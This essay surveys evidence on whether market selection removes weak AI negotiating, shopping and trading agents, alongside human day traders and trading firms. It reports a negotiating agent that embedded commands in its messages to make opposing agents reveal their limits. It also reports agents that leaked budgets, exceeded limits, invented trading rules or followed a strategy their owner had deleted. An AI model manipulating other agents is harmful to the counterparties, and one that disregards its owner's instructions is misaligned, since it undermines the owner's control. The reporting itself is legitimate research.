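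An AI agent's bias may be easier to see than a person's, because anyone with access to a popular model can negotiate with it thousands of times and learn when it concedes. Its private instructions are harder to discover, and its claim to have a better offer elsewhere may be a bluff. Repeated refusals may be some evidence of bias, but an accurate agent can refuse offers too.

An owner can also make an agent stubborn without giving it a false belief. The bike's seller could tell an accurate agent never to accept less than $180. If buyers knew about the instruction, it would have the same effect as the mistake about the dealer. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem covers this kind of delegation, so a player can almost always gain from a representative whose preferences differ somewhat from its own. An agent that pursues something other than its owner's profit may earn its owner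 more than one that pursues only profit, and selection by profit would then keep it.

### Tough and friendly agents

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested how an agent's manner affects its results. In their competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer, producing about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

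Warm agents reached deals more often but earned less from each deal. In the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents earned more when they reached a deal, though the two sides together created less value. This fits the theory's claim that toughness brings a larger share, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal. The warmth and dominance scores measure the style of the instructions, so they don't test whether false beliefs help.

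The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by manipulation. It embedded commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their limits, and then pressed them whenever they offered less. An owner who looked only at the value claimed would choose this agent, even though its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The opponents were also language models, but their ratings correlated moderately with people's. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so annoying an opponent had no effect on later business.

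The agent with the best combined results planned carefully before negotiating and concealed its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. An owner could therefore get most of the manipulative agent's benefit without its drawbacks, but would need to measure more than profit per deal to see this.

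Tough instructions mattered less in the market for employees' belongings described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the effect wasn't statistically significant, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. A higher asking price may have worked as a commitment in a way that a forceful style didn't, or those items may have been worth more. With only 69 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect that would show up in 120,000 negotiations.

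A limited budget can have the same effect as stubbornness. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate over electronics, vehicles and homes with real retail prices. They tested five buyer budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across these budgets. Part of this difference is probably automatic, because a buyer that keeps to a low budget can close a deal only at a low price. But buyers with large budgets also tended to accept any offer they could afford, despite instructions to get the lowest price.

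Some buyers paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it, despite being instructed not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. Being observable therefore helps an agent that refuses to concede but can hurt one that concedes easily.

### Who pays for a weak agent

Zhu and colleagues compared nine models as both buyers and sellers. The choice of seller affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer. Changing the buyer altered the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, whereas changing the seller altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

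They then compared weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, on 39 products that every pairing had traded. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received about 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. When a weaker model was the buyer, it paid 1% to 2% more. These percentages compare average payments of more than $1.2 million, so they mostly reflect sales of expensive homes.

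Zhu and colleagues describe the fall in the weak seller's price as a fall in earnings, which understates the seller's loss of profit. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the usual price, a 14% lower price would remove about 70% of its profit. A business that tracked its margins would probably notice a loss this large and replace the agent.

But the business would have to look at more than one measure. Selecting by sales would favour GPT-3.5, which closed more deals than average but with thin margins. Selecting by profit rate would favour GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate but closed few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced deal volume and profit rate, and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

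Some losses occur because agents ignore their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget as a buyer in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. For most of the stronger models, both rates were below 3%. An owner can easily detect such errors by comparing each deal with the limit, and could prevent them with ordinary software that blocks any payment above it. This would remove the error from the results without making the agent a better negotiator.

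### Losses that users do not notice

By contrast, the buyer who pays 2% too much can't tell from the receipt, because it doesn't show what another agent would have paid. Suppose prices for comparable purchases have a standard deviation of 10%. A customer would need about 200 purchases with each of two agents for a 2% difference between them to exceed two standard errors. Few people buy enough of anything to run this test, but a company with thousands of customers could.

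Anthropic's experiment tested whether people notice a worse agent. In December 2025, 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated on a workplace messaging platform with no human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and later carried out the 186 deals from one of them, worth just over $4,000 in total. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

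For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so a price disadvantage of this size on each would total roughly $14.

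The people represented by weaker agents bore these losses, but they rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

The fairness ratings are stronger evidence than the ranking for the claim that users don't notice worse results. With 28 people, at least 20 would have to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 65% of all users preferred it, an experiment of this size would still miss the preference about 70% of the time. Some people may therefore have noticed that their results were worse. But 11 of the 28 preferred the weaker agent's results even when they saw both sets, and a normal customer would see only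 one.

An owner who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to replace the agent. In the betting market, the loss would still reduce the agent's wealth and therefore the size of its future bets. A shopping agent usually spends its owner's income, which doesn't depend on how well the agent bargains, so the loss may not reduce its activity. The owner may also have a good reason to keep the agent. If a stronger model costs $3 more per negotiation to run and saves $2.50, the weaker one is the better choice.

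### Taking the first offer

Replacing an agent doesn't help much if the alternatives have the same fault. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid for one of the offers they received. Every model they tested chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. In most cases, the models chose the first offer 10 to 30 times as often as the third. Even in its best result, GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first offer 4.5 times as often.

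An agent that takes the first offer loses nothing if all the offers are equally good. But suppose three businesses independently set prices anywhere between $10 and $20. The first offer to arrive would cost $15 on average and the cheapest $12.50, so the agent would pay 20% more. The customer would probably not notice, because $15 is a normal price in this market.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that this bias helps explain why customers did worse when they got more search results. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus what they paid) fell when the number of results rose from three to 100. It fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, so they may also have chosen worse ones to contact.

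More capable models didn't reliably avoid the bias toward accepting the first offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt to manipulate it in the experiment, including fake awards and planted instructions, but in some tests it accepted the first offer every time. Switching between these models would therefore do little to protect customers from the bias, although it might help them avoid other losses.

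Bansal and colleagues kept the same agents and businesses throughout, so they didn't observe selection. If profitable businesses expanded and unprofitable ones closed, the customer agents' bias would favour businesses that answered quickly, even if slower ones were cheaper or better. Customers could probably avoid much of the problem by telling their agents to collect several offers before paying, but only those who knew about the bias would have a reason to do so.

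## Trading records of people and conventional algorithms

Day traders buy and sell the same shares within a day, so they can see their losses by the evening, whereas shoppers rarely find out what a weak agent costs them. If losing money is enough to make people leave a market, unprofitable day traders should be among the first to leave.

*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studied every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006. The exchange's records identify the trader behind each order, which made it possible to follow individuals for years. In an average month, almost 140,000 people day traded, nearly 1% of the country's adults. As a group, they lost about 0.07% a day before costs and 0.24% after commissions and taxes. The group lost money after costs in all 15 years.

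### Day traders who keep losing

Most day traders gave up fairly quickly. Of those who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still doing it a year later, 24% after two years and 15% after three. Heavy losers left sooner. Traders who lost between 0.85% and 0.90% a day were 72% more likely to quit in a given month than those who made a tiny profit. Traders who lost 0.25% to 0.30% a day were only 6% more likely to quit, although at that rate, someone who traded with their whole account every day would lose more than a fifth of it in 100 days.

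Experienced traders hardly responded to losses. Each month, among people who had day traded on at least 50 days, 4.7% of those with past losses began a break of a year or more, compared with 3.6% of those with past profits. The losers in this group outnumbered the winners by about 15 to 1. If both rates stayed the same and nobody joined either group or moved between them, the two groups would take about 20 years to become equal in size.

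New people took up day trading, especially after the market had risen or other day traders had had a good week. Day trading stayed at around a fifth of all trading from 1995 to 2006. Friedman's changing body of amateurs fits part of this record, but many people kept day trading after losing money. In the published version of the study, *Learning, Fast or Slow* (2020), Barber and colleagues attribute 74% of day trading to people with a history of losses and estimate that 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future.

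Some economists have defended day trading as a sensible way for people to find out whether they have talent. Suppose 1,000 people try it each year. Of these, 950 have no talent, lose $1,000 each and quit after a year, while the other 50 earn $3,000 a year for ten years. The untalented lose $950,000 in total and the talented earn $1.5 million, so the average newcomer can expect to gain $550 and is right to try. In any one year, the market would contain 950 untalented traders and 500 talented ones, 50 from each of the last ten years, so day traders as a group would also make a profit. Barber and colleagues show that the average newcomer's expected result and the group's yearly result always have the same sign if the numbers entering and leaving are stable and the talented stay longer. In Taiwan, day traders as a group lost money every year, so the average newcomer should have expected to lose.

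People may also trade for fun. Barber and colleagues cite evidence that trading on the Taiwan exchange fell by about a quarter when the country introduced a national lottery. They can't separate enjoyment from overconfidence, but both weaken selection in the same way, because a trader with a salary can keep using it to cover losses.

### Skill, luck and trading costs

A small minority were good at day trading. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The cross-section of speculator skill*, ranked the exchange's day traders by one year's returns and checked how they did the next. In an average year, 277,000 people day traded more than about $20,000 worth of shares, and about a fifth of them made a profit after costs. But only the top 4,000 or so, about one in 14 of those winners, reliably made a profit as a group the following year. Someone who hired one of last year's profitable traders at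 random would therefore probably be disappointed. The top 500 did much better, earning 0.38% a day after costs the following year.

Trading costs weaken the link between accuracy and profit. In the 2018 study, traders who had day traded on 21 to 40 days in the previous year and made a profit went on to gain 0.12% a day before costs but lose 0.02% after them. They could predict prices, but not well enough to cover commissions and the tax on sales. Profitable traders with more than 80 days of activity gained 0.33% a day before costs and 0.12% after. The few people who stayed and kept earning were therefore good short-term forecasters, but a market that removed everyone who lost money would also remove some decent forecasters.

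### High-frequency firms

Professional trading firms have less reason to tolerate losses. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues followed the trading of 16 high-frequency firms in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. These firms use fast programs to trade for their own profit.

The same few firms earned most of the trading revenue. The median firm earned about 7,000 kronor a day, while a firm at the 90th percentile earned about 61,000. A firm whose revenue was one standard deviation above average in one month was typically 0.63 standard deviations above average in the next. If luck alone decided the ranking, that figure would be close to zero. Revenue remained about as concentrated as in a market that three or four firms share equally, and this concentration showed no clear trend over the five years.

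In their first month in a stock, entrants had about a 1.4% chance of leaving it each day, which would remove about a quarter of them within 21 trading days. They reacted more slowly than established firms, made fewer trades and had lower revenue. But their revenue per krona traded was not significantly different, so their trades don't seem to have been worse.

The fastest firm took in about five times as much as firms outside the fastest five, but it didn't reliably earn more per krona traded. Baron and colleagues conclude that the fastest firms captured more opportunities but were no more accurate than others at processing information.

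Suppose two programs detect a jump in the price of a stock-index future, and both calculate that a share on offer at 100 kronor is now worth 100.05. The faster one buys every share on offer at 100, leaving none for the slower one. A program can therefore drive out another with the same beliefs by being a few microseconds faster, whereas in the betting market trading can't change the ratio of wealth between two agents with the same beliefs.

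Firms also had to keep getting faster to win. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, so a firm that led in 2010 and changed nothing would have fallen behind, even if its forecasts stayed as good. There is some evidence that speed itself raises revenue. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, the firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their results more than those that moved down, although only seven firms changed rank.

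A fast firm with bad forecasts would presumably lose money quickly, so firms must need some accuracy. But such firms may never have traded enough to be included in the sample, which excludes nine self-described high-frequency firms because of their low trading volume. Among the firms in the sample, speed seems to have mattered more than any difference in accuracy.

High-frequency firms also have a steady supply of people to trade against. *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2012) found that part of these firms' profits in US stock-index futures came from institutions and small investors. An institution that trades to adjust its portfolio may accept a small loss on each trade as a cost and keep trading.

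### Pricing errors that shrink

Competition can correct a price without removing any trader. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict stock returns. Compared with the period each study covered, profits from trading on these patterns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

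McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall as an upper limit on how much of the original profit was a statistical accident. They attribute the further fall to investors learning about the patterns and trading on them. So competition probably removed much of the mispricing, but about two-fifths of the original return remained. Returns were higher in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where correcting a price costs more. Some of what remains may be a reward for risk rather than mispricing. The investors who caused the original errors needn't have gone broke or learned anything, because other people's trades could correct the prices.

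### August 2007

When many funds exploit the same patterns, they end up holding similar portfolios. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) examines hedge funds that use statistical models to buy some shares and bet against others. Competition had been reducing the returns on these strategies for years, and the funds borrowed more to keep their investors' returns up. If competition halves a strategy's return, a fund can restore its investors' return by doubling its positions, but this also doubles any loss.

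In the week of 6 August 2007, many of these funds suffered losses far larger than their models allowed for. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry's history. Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had to sell its portfolio in a hurry, possibly to cover losses on credit investments. This lowered the prices of shares it had owned and raised those of shares it had bet against. Funds with similar positions lost money and cut them, which moved prices further in the same direction. Much of this movement reversed on 10 August, but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery.

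Khandani and Lo call this explanation tentative because they couldn't see the funds' actual trades. Their later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), supports it with a simulated market-making strategy that lost heavily that week but was profitable before and after.

Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" in August 2007. If returns followed a normal distribution, we wouldn't expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. Any model that produced this figure had badly underestimated the chance of large losses, and years of profits had not exposed the error. Selection may have made the problem worse, because the funds that borrowed most would have reported the highest returns in quiet years. The crisis was also a poor test of forecasting, because a fund that had to sell on 9 August did worse than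 one with the same portfolio that could wait another day.

### Records that hide rare losses

A manager with no skill can produce an excellent record by selling insurance against rare events. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagine a manager called Oz who raises $100 million. He picks an event with a 10% chance of happening that year and sells 111 options on it, each paying $1 million if it happens. At a fair price of $100,000 each, the options bring in $11.1 million. Oz puts the whole $111.1 million into Treasury bills that pay 4%, so he can always meet the claims.

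If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. If it does, Oz pays out $111 million and his investors keep about $4.5 million. On average, the fund earns little more than the Treasury bills alone would. But Oz has a 59% chance of five good years in a row. He charges the customary 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above the benchmark, so he can expect to collect over $19 million in fees in that time.

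The method works for any target. Suppose Oz wants to multiply the fund by x, ignoring interest. For each dollar in the fund, he sells x options that pay $1 with probability 1 − 1/x. At a fair price, they bring in

x(1 − 1/x) = x − 1 dollars.

Together with the original dollar, this gives him x dollars, exactly enough to pay every claim. The fund therefore grows by a factor of x with probability 1/x and otherwise loses everything.

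To beat a benchmark by 10% a year, x is 1.1, so an imitator has about a 91% chance of succeeding for one year and a 62% chance for five. Suppose 100 skilled managers beat the benchmark by exactly 10% every year, and 1,000 imitators copy their results this way. After five years, about 621 imitators still have perfect records, so only 14% of the perfect records belong to skilled managers. Even if imitators who fail never start again, it takes about 25 years for the skilled managers to outnumber the remaining imitators.

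The 2010 version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, shows that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

A miscalibrated manager could do by accident what Oz does knowingly. Project Syndicate's *Hedge funds the sting is in the tail* points out that investors fare no better if Oz honestly believes the event is much less likely than 10%. In the betting market, an agent that put the chance at 2% would gain about 9% on an accurate rival in every year without the event and lose 80% relative to that rival when the event happened. It would need about 19 years without the event to make up for one such loss. But it would have a 59% chance of being ahead after five years, and in that case its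 owner would have no example of the event to check its forecasts against.

Foster and Young cite research showing that many hedge funds that invest in shares have payoffs like those from selling insurance against a market fall. This doesn't prove that the managers intend to mislead anyone, since they may think the insurance is overpriced.

### What counts as leaving

Foster and Young also note that Oz can close his fund after a crash and open another under a different name the next year. Anyone counting funds would then see one failure and one new entrant, even though the same manager runs both funds with the same strategy.

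Knight Capital had been in business since 1995 and was one of the largest traders of US shares when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server then ran an obsolete function, which sent millions of unintended orders. The loss had nothing to do with Knight's forecasts, and its earlier profitable trading had not tested the faulty function because Knight had stopped using it years before.

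Knight survived on emergency funding from investors and in December 2012 agreed to merge with GETCO, another trading firm. The merged company, KCG, had trading revenue of $904 million in 2013 and $1.27 billion in 2014, according to public filings collected by Baron and colleagues. One morning's error had ended Knight's independence, but much of its business continued within KCG. Baron and colleagues don't count mergers as exits in their Swedish data, so a firm in that data that merged as Knight did would not be counted as a failure.

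Counts of exits can also overstate how much bad judgment has left the market. Barber and colleagues count people as having quit after 12 months without a day trade, but some of them may now hold shares for longer and make the same mistakes. A high-frequency firm that stops trading one Swedish stock counts as leaving that stock, even if it runs the same program in others. Trading software can return especially easily, because its owner can close one account and start the same program in another on the same day.

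## Trading records of language-model agents

In early 2026, thousands of copies of one language model traded against each other with real money for three weeks. The DX Research Group, a company that builds markets for AI agents, launched 12 new memecoins (cryptocurrencies with no business behind them) and let only agents trade them. The owners of 3,505 agents funded them with ether, a cryptocurrency. Owners set five sliders, including how much risk to take and how often to trade, and could add written instructions, but they couldn't choose individual trades.

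T.J. Barton and colleagues, who work for the company, report that the median account ended with 49.2% of its stake and that 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that swapped its whole account 30 times would have lost half its value even if prices had not moved. As a group, however, the owners withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, probably because larger accounts lost a smaller share than the typical one or because a few big winners offset many losers.

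This market resembled the betting market in the theorems, since much of what one agent gained came from the others. But the agents shared a model and often bought the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two agents' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of tokens. When copies of a model buy together, the first to act get the lowest prices. So some of the money probably went to agents that happened to act a few minutes earlier rather than to better forecasters.

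*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on this fleet, describes errors that the developers found before launch. In tests, the agents cited trading rules they had made up in 57% of their decisions to sell. The developers cut this to 3% by removing law-like wording from the prompt and telling the agents not to treat past decisions as precedents. They revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. Trading losses could hardly have corrected the error, because every agent ran on the same model and prompt.

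Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the developers moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

### The second fleet

From June to August 2026, users of the company's next product created more than 500 agents, of which roughly 100 were active at a time. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders bet with borrowed money. Most accounts were paper accounts, which started with an imaginary $10,000 and traded at live prices. In mid-August, the company compared them with human traders on the same exchange.

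| | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made a profit, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per round trip | −0.094% | 0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| New positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |

The agents made only 353 round trips (opening a position and closing it again) in the four days, and positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together. The researchers estimate that ignoring this correlation makes margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the standard error of the agents' win rate is about 6.5 points, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in profitable accounts.

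The human sample came from a leaderboard, which probably leaves out many people who lost heavily and quit, so it may overstate how well human traders do. The paper-trading accounts overstate the agents' performance, because their orders never moved the price and they paid none of the regular charges for holding a position. By late July the fleet had lost $217,000, mostly in simulated money, and it would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

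### Bets that ignored risk

The agents typically borrowed enough to hold positions worth five times their stake, however volatile the asset was. When the researchers sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by the asset's recent volatility, median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the least volatile.

At that leverage, a 20% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. A typical daily move was about 1.5% in the calmest group and 8.6% in the wildest, so losing the whole stake in a day would take a move about 13 times the usual size in the calmest group but only 2.3 times in the wildest. The log-optimal rule makes position size inversely proportional to the variance of returns, so for the same expected return, positions in the wildest group would be about 32 times smaller than in the calmest. The median position lost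 0.11% in the calmest group and 0.98% in the wildest.

An exchange liquidates a position, closing it automatically, when a loss uses up most of the trader's stake. Liquidations ended 205 of the 6,400 positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that followed recent price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at its highest setting held about 11% of positions but had 128 of the liquidations. Roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of other agents' positions. Trend-following agents with the slider at a lower setting held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

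These losses came from 70 different agents, so closing the worst few accounts would have prevented few of them. Changing the frequency setting might have prevented most of them, although the people who chose the highest frequency may also have given riskier instructions. The owners were partly at fault, because agents took more leverage when their owners moved the risk slider up and usually stayed close to any figure an owner named.

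In 45% of cases, the agents wrote down how far the price would have to move to cause liquidation before they opened the position. They still chose the same position sizes, and liquidation was more common in these cases (5.8% compared with 1.2%). The researchers think the agents did this calculation mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade. An agent can therefore assess a risk correctly and still ignore it when choosing how much to bet.

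The list of assets shown to each agent also affected its choices. The list contained nine assets: the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most heavily traded. Those nine accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected if the agents had chosen at random. The third-biggest riser, which was on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth-biggest, which wasn't.

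When agents bought assets that were rising fast, the price had typically gone up 1.4% in the previous four hours and then barely changed in the next four. Language models in laboratory markets also predicted that price rises would continue.

The agents might have lost less with simple exit rules. The researchers calculated that closing every position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of that improvement would have come from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules the researchers tested would have made the fleet profitable, so bad exits explain only part of the losses.

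### Whether past winners kept winning

Keeping the most profitable agents improves a fleet only if those agents keep outperforming the others. In this fleet, the correlation between agents' ranks in one period and the next was 0.018. The comparable figure for the monthly revenue of the high-frequency trading firms in Sweden was 0.63.

The estimated correlation of 0.018 is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.93 suggests a sample of only about 25 agents, which could easily miss a true correlation of 0.3. A second test gave a correlation of 0.070 (p = 0.118), which suggests about 500 observations. If those were independent, the true correlation is unlikely to be above about 0.16. Even at 0.16, an owner who kept the top fifth of agents could expect them to do only about 0.2 standard deviations better than average in the next period. Keeping past winners would therefore have improved the fleet only slightly,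 and at 0.018 hardly at all.

Luck is the most likely reason. The researchers ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one pair, one agent lost $88 while the other made $21. An owner who kept only the more profitable agent would have shut down an identical one. No trading style, prompt template or group of agents reliably made a profit, so there may have been no lasting skill to select for.

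The fleet might have shown more stable differences if it had contained more models. On one day in July, 86 of the 91 active agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.7-plus. But when the company tested three models on 416 situations recorded from the live market, each fell short of the best achievable result by almost the same amount, between 2.63% and 2.64%. The test cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-plus, so an owner who deducted computing costs from profits would have had reason to choose the cheaper model, regardless of which forecast better.

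In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents' decisions earn more than they cost. They found that models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, for example, while GLM-4.7 timed its trades badly. Giving an agent more capital or letting it trade more often only amplified or weakened the value of its timing.

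Owners couldn't always correct an agent by changing its instructions. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. The agents kept notes, and an old instruction could survive in them.

The DX Research Group studied its own products in both cases. It had little reason to invent losses, and the researchers say they retracted three earlier findings, including two claims that one group of agents was profitable. They also conclude that the software around a model matters more than the model, which suits a company that builds such software. The evidence on liquidations and screen layout supports this conclusion for these fleets, but one model dominated each fleet, so neither could provide much evidence about differences between models.

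### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a contest organised by the start-up Nof1, compares models more directly. In its first season, six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures for 17 days in October and November 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the same top two but different losses for the others, and ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above Grok 4, whereas Sina ranks it below.

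Halfway through the season, both leaders had more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading in the same assets with similar leverage and found that it did as well as the best model about 10% of the time. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time. The leaders later lost most of their gains, and Ross concluded that none of the models had done better than chance.

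The next season, 1.5, began in November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares. Each model competed in four contests with different rules and had $10,000 for each contest. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 resulting accounts made a profit and that their combined value fell by about a third. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across all four contests. It gained 35% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results, but averaged less than 5% in the other three.

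The winner of the first season therefore didn't win the next one. Qwen made 43 trades in the whole first season and 1,418 in just one of the later contests. The assets, the rules and some of the models had changed, so the results aren't a clean test of whether rankings last. Sina reports that season 2 had not started by late November 2026 and that Nof1 plans to use it mainly to test its own models.

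Other contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, and according to ThinkAdvisor, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. As with Borel's coin-tossers, one profitable contestant among several is weak evidence of skill. Recall's *In the Arena* describes a contest in which 14 model instances traded a single asset with real money. The organisers concluded that the models weren't ready to trade unsupervised, although some seemed able to recognise a crash.

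Public contests may also miss the best agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone with a profitable agent would keep quiet about it. Contestants lack the data and fast execution that a large fund could provide. And a model can forecast well without trading well. In a separate test, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025.

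### Longer tests and more bets

A longer contest helps to separate skill from luck, but two months is still short. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, where agents make one decision a day on each of two shares and two cryptocurrencies, using live prices but simulated portfolios. An agent based on GPT-4.1 reached a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 on Tesla shares, compared with 6.00 for holding them, but holding them earned more, 46.9% compared with 40.8%. Confirming such a small difference in Sharpe ratios would take about 18 years by the formula that Scholl and colleagues used.

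The same agent gained 3.8% on shares in BioMarin, a drug company, over a period when holding them lost 6.9%. But it lost 3.3% on Bitcoin, more than the versions based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the contest, agent design affected results more than the choice of model did. The published formula for daily returns doesn't subtract trading costs. It also gives an agent no return on days when it chooses to hold, even if it already owns the asset, so the ranking may partly reflect how often an agent chooses "buy" again instead of "hold".

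The models haven't done much better when given more assets to trade. In *AI-Trader*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025) let six models research and trade US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that most had poor returns and weak risk control. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) note in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* that in StockBench, a four-month benchmark using large US companies, most models failed to beat holding the shares.

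Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have also struggled. In *Quant-Arena*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked nine current models to design a trading strategy for Chinese shares. The models got feedback on results from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers tested each final strategy on 2024 data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every share. The models may have learned about 2024 in training, which should have helped them.

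In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) backtested LLM-based strategies across two decades and more than 100 shares. The advantages that earlier studies reported shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell.

Many published results come from much shorter tests. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Of the ten that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no test lasting a year or more. None of the studies fully documented trading costs or how the researchers had chosen the version they reported. In one, the researchers chose the agent's attitude to risk by checking which setting earned most during the test itself. When a setting is selected for its profit, some of that profit will usually be luck.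 Trading costs can matter as much. When other researchers repeated a test of one well-known system, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that one model trading the same historical data several times can get Sharpe ratios anywhere from −1 to 2, even on settings meant to remove randomness, so rankings of models change from run to run. The rankings were much more stable when the models wrote a trading strategy as code and a computer followed it. Competition can select among such programs more reliably, because a program that made money last month will follow the same rules next month, although those rules may stop being profitable.

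| Test | Length | What the agents traded | Evidence on whether rankings last |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX Research Group's second fleet | About ten weeks | About 100 futures contracts | Correlation between periods close to zero |
| Alpha Arena | 17 days, then about two weeks | Six cryptocurrencies, then tokens following US technology shares | Different winner each season |
| Agent Market Arena | Two months | Two shares and two cryptocurrencies | Order of models differed between assets |
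| Quant-Arena | One test year | Chinese shares | Only one year, so no second ranking to compare |
| AlphaForgeBench | Repeated runs on past prices | Seven assets | Unstable when models trade directly, stable when they write code |

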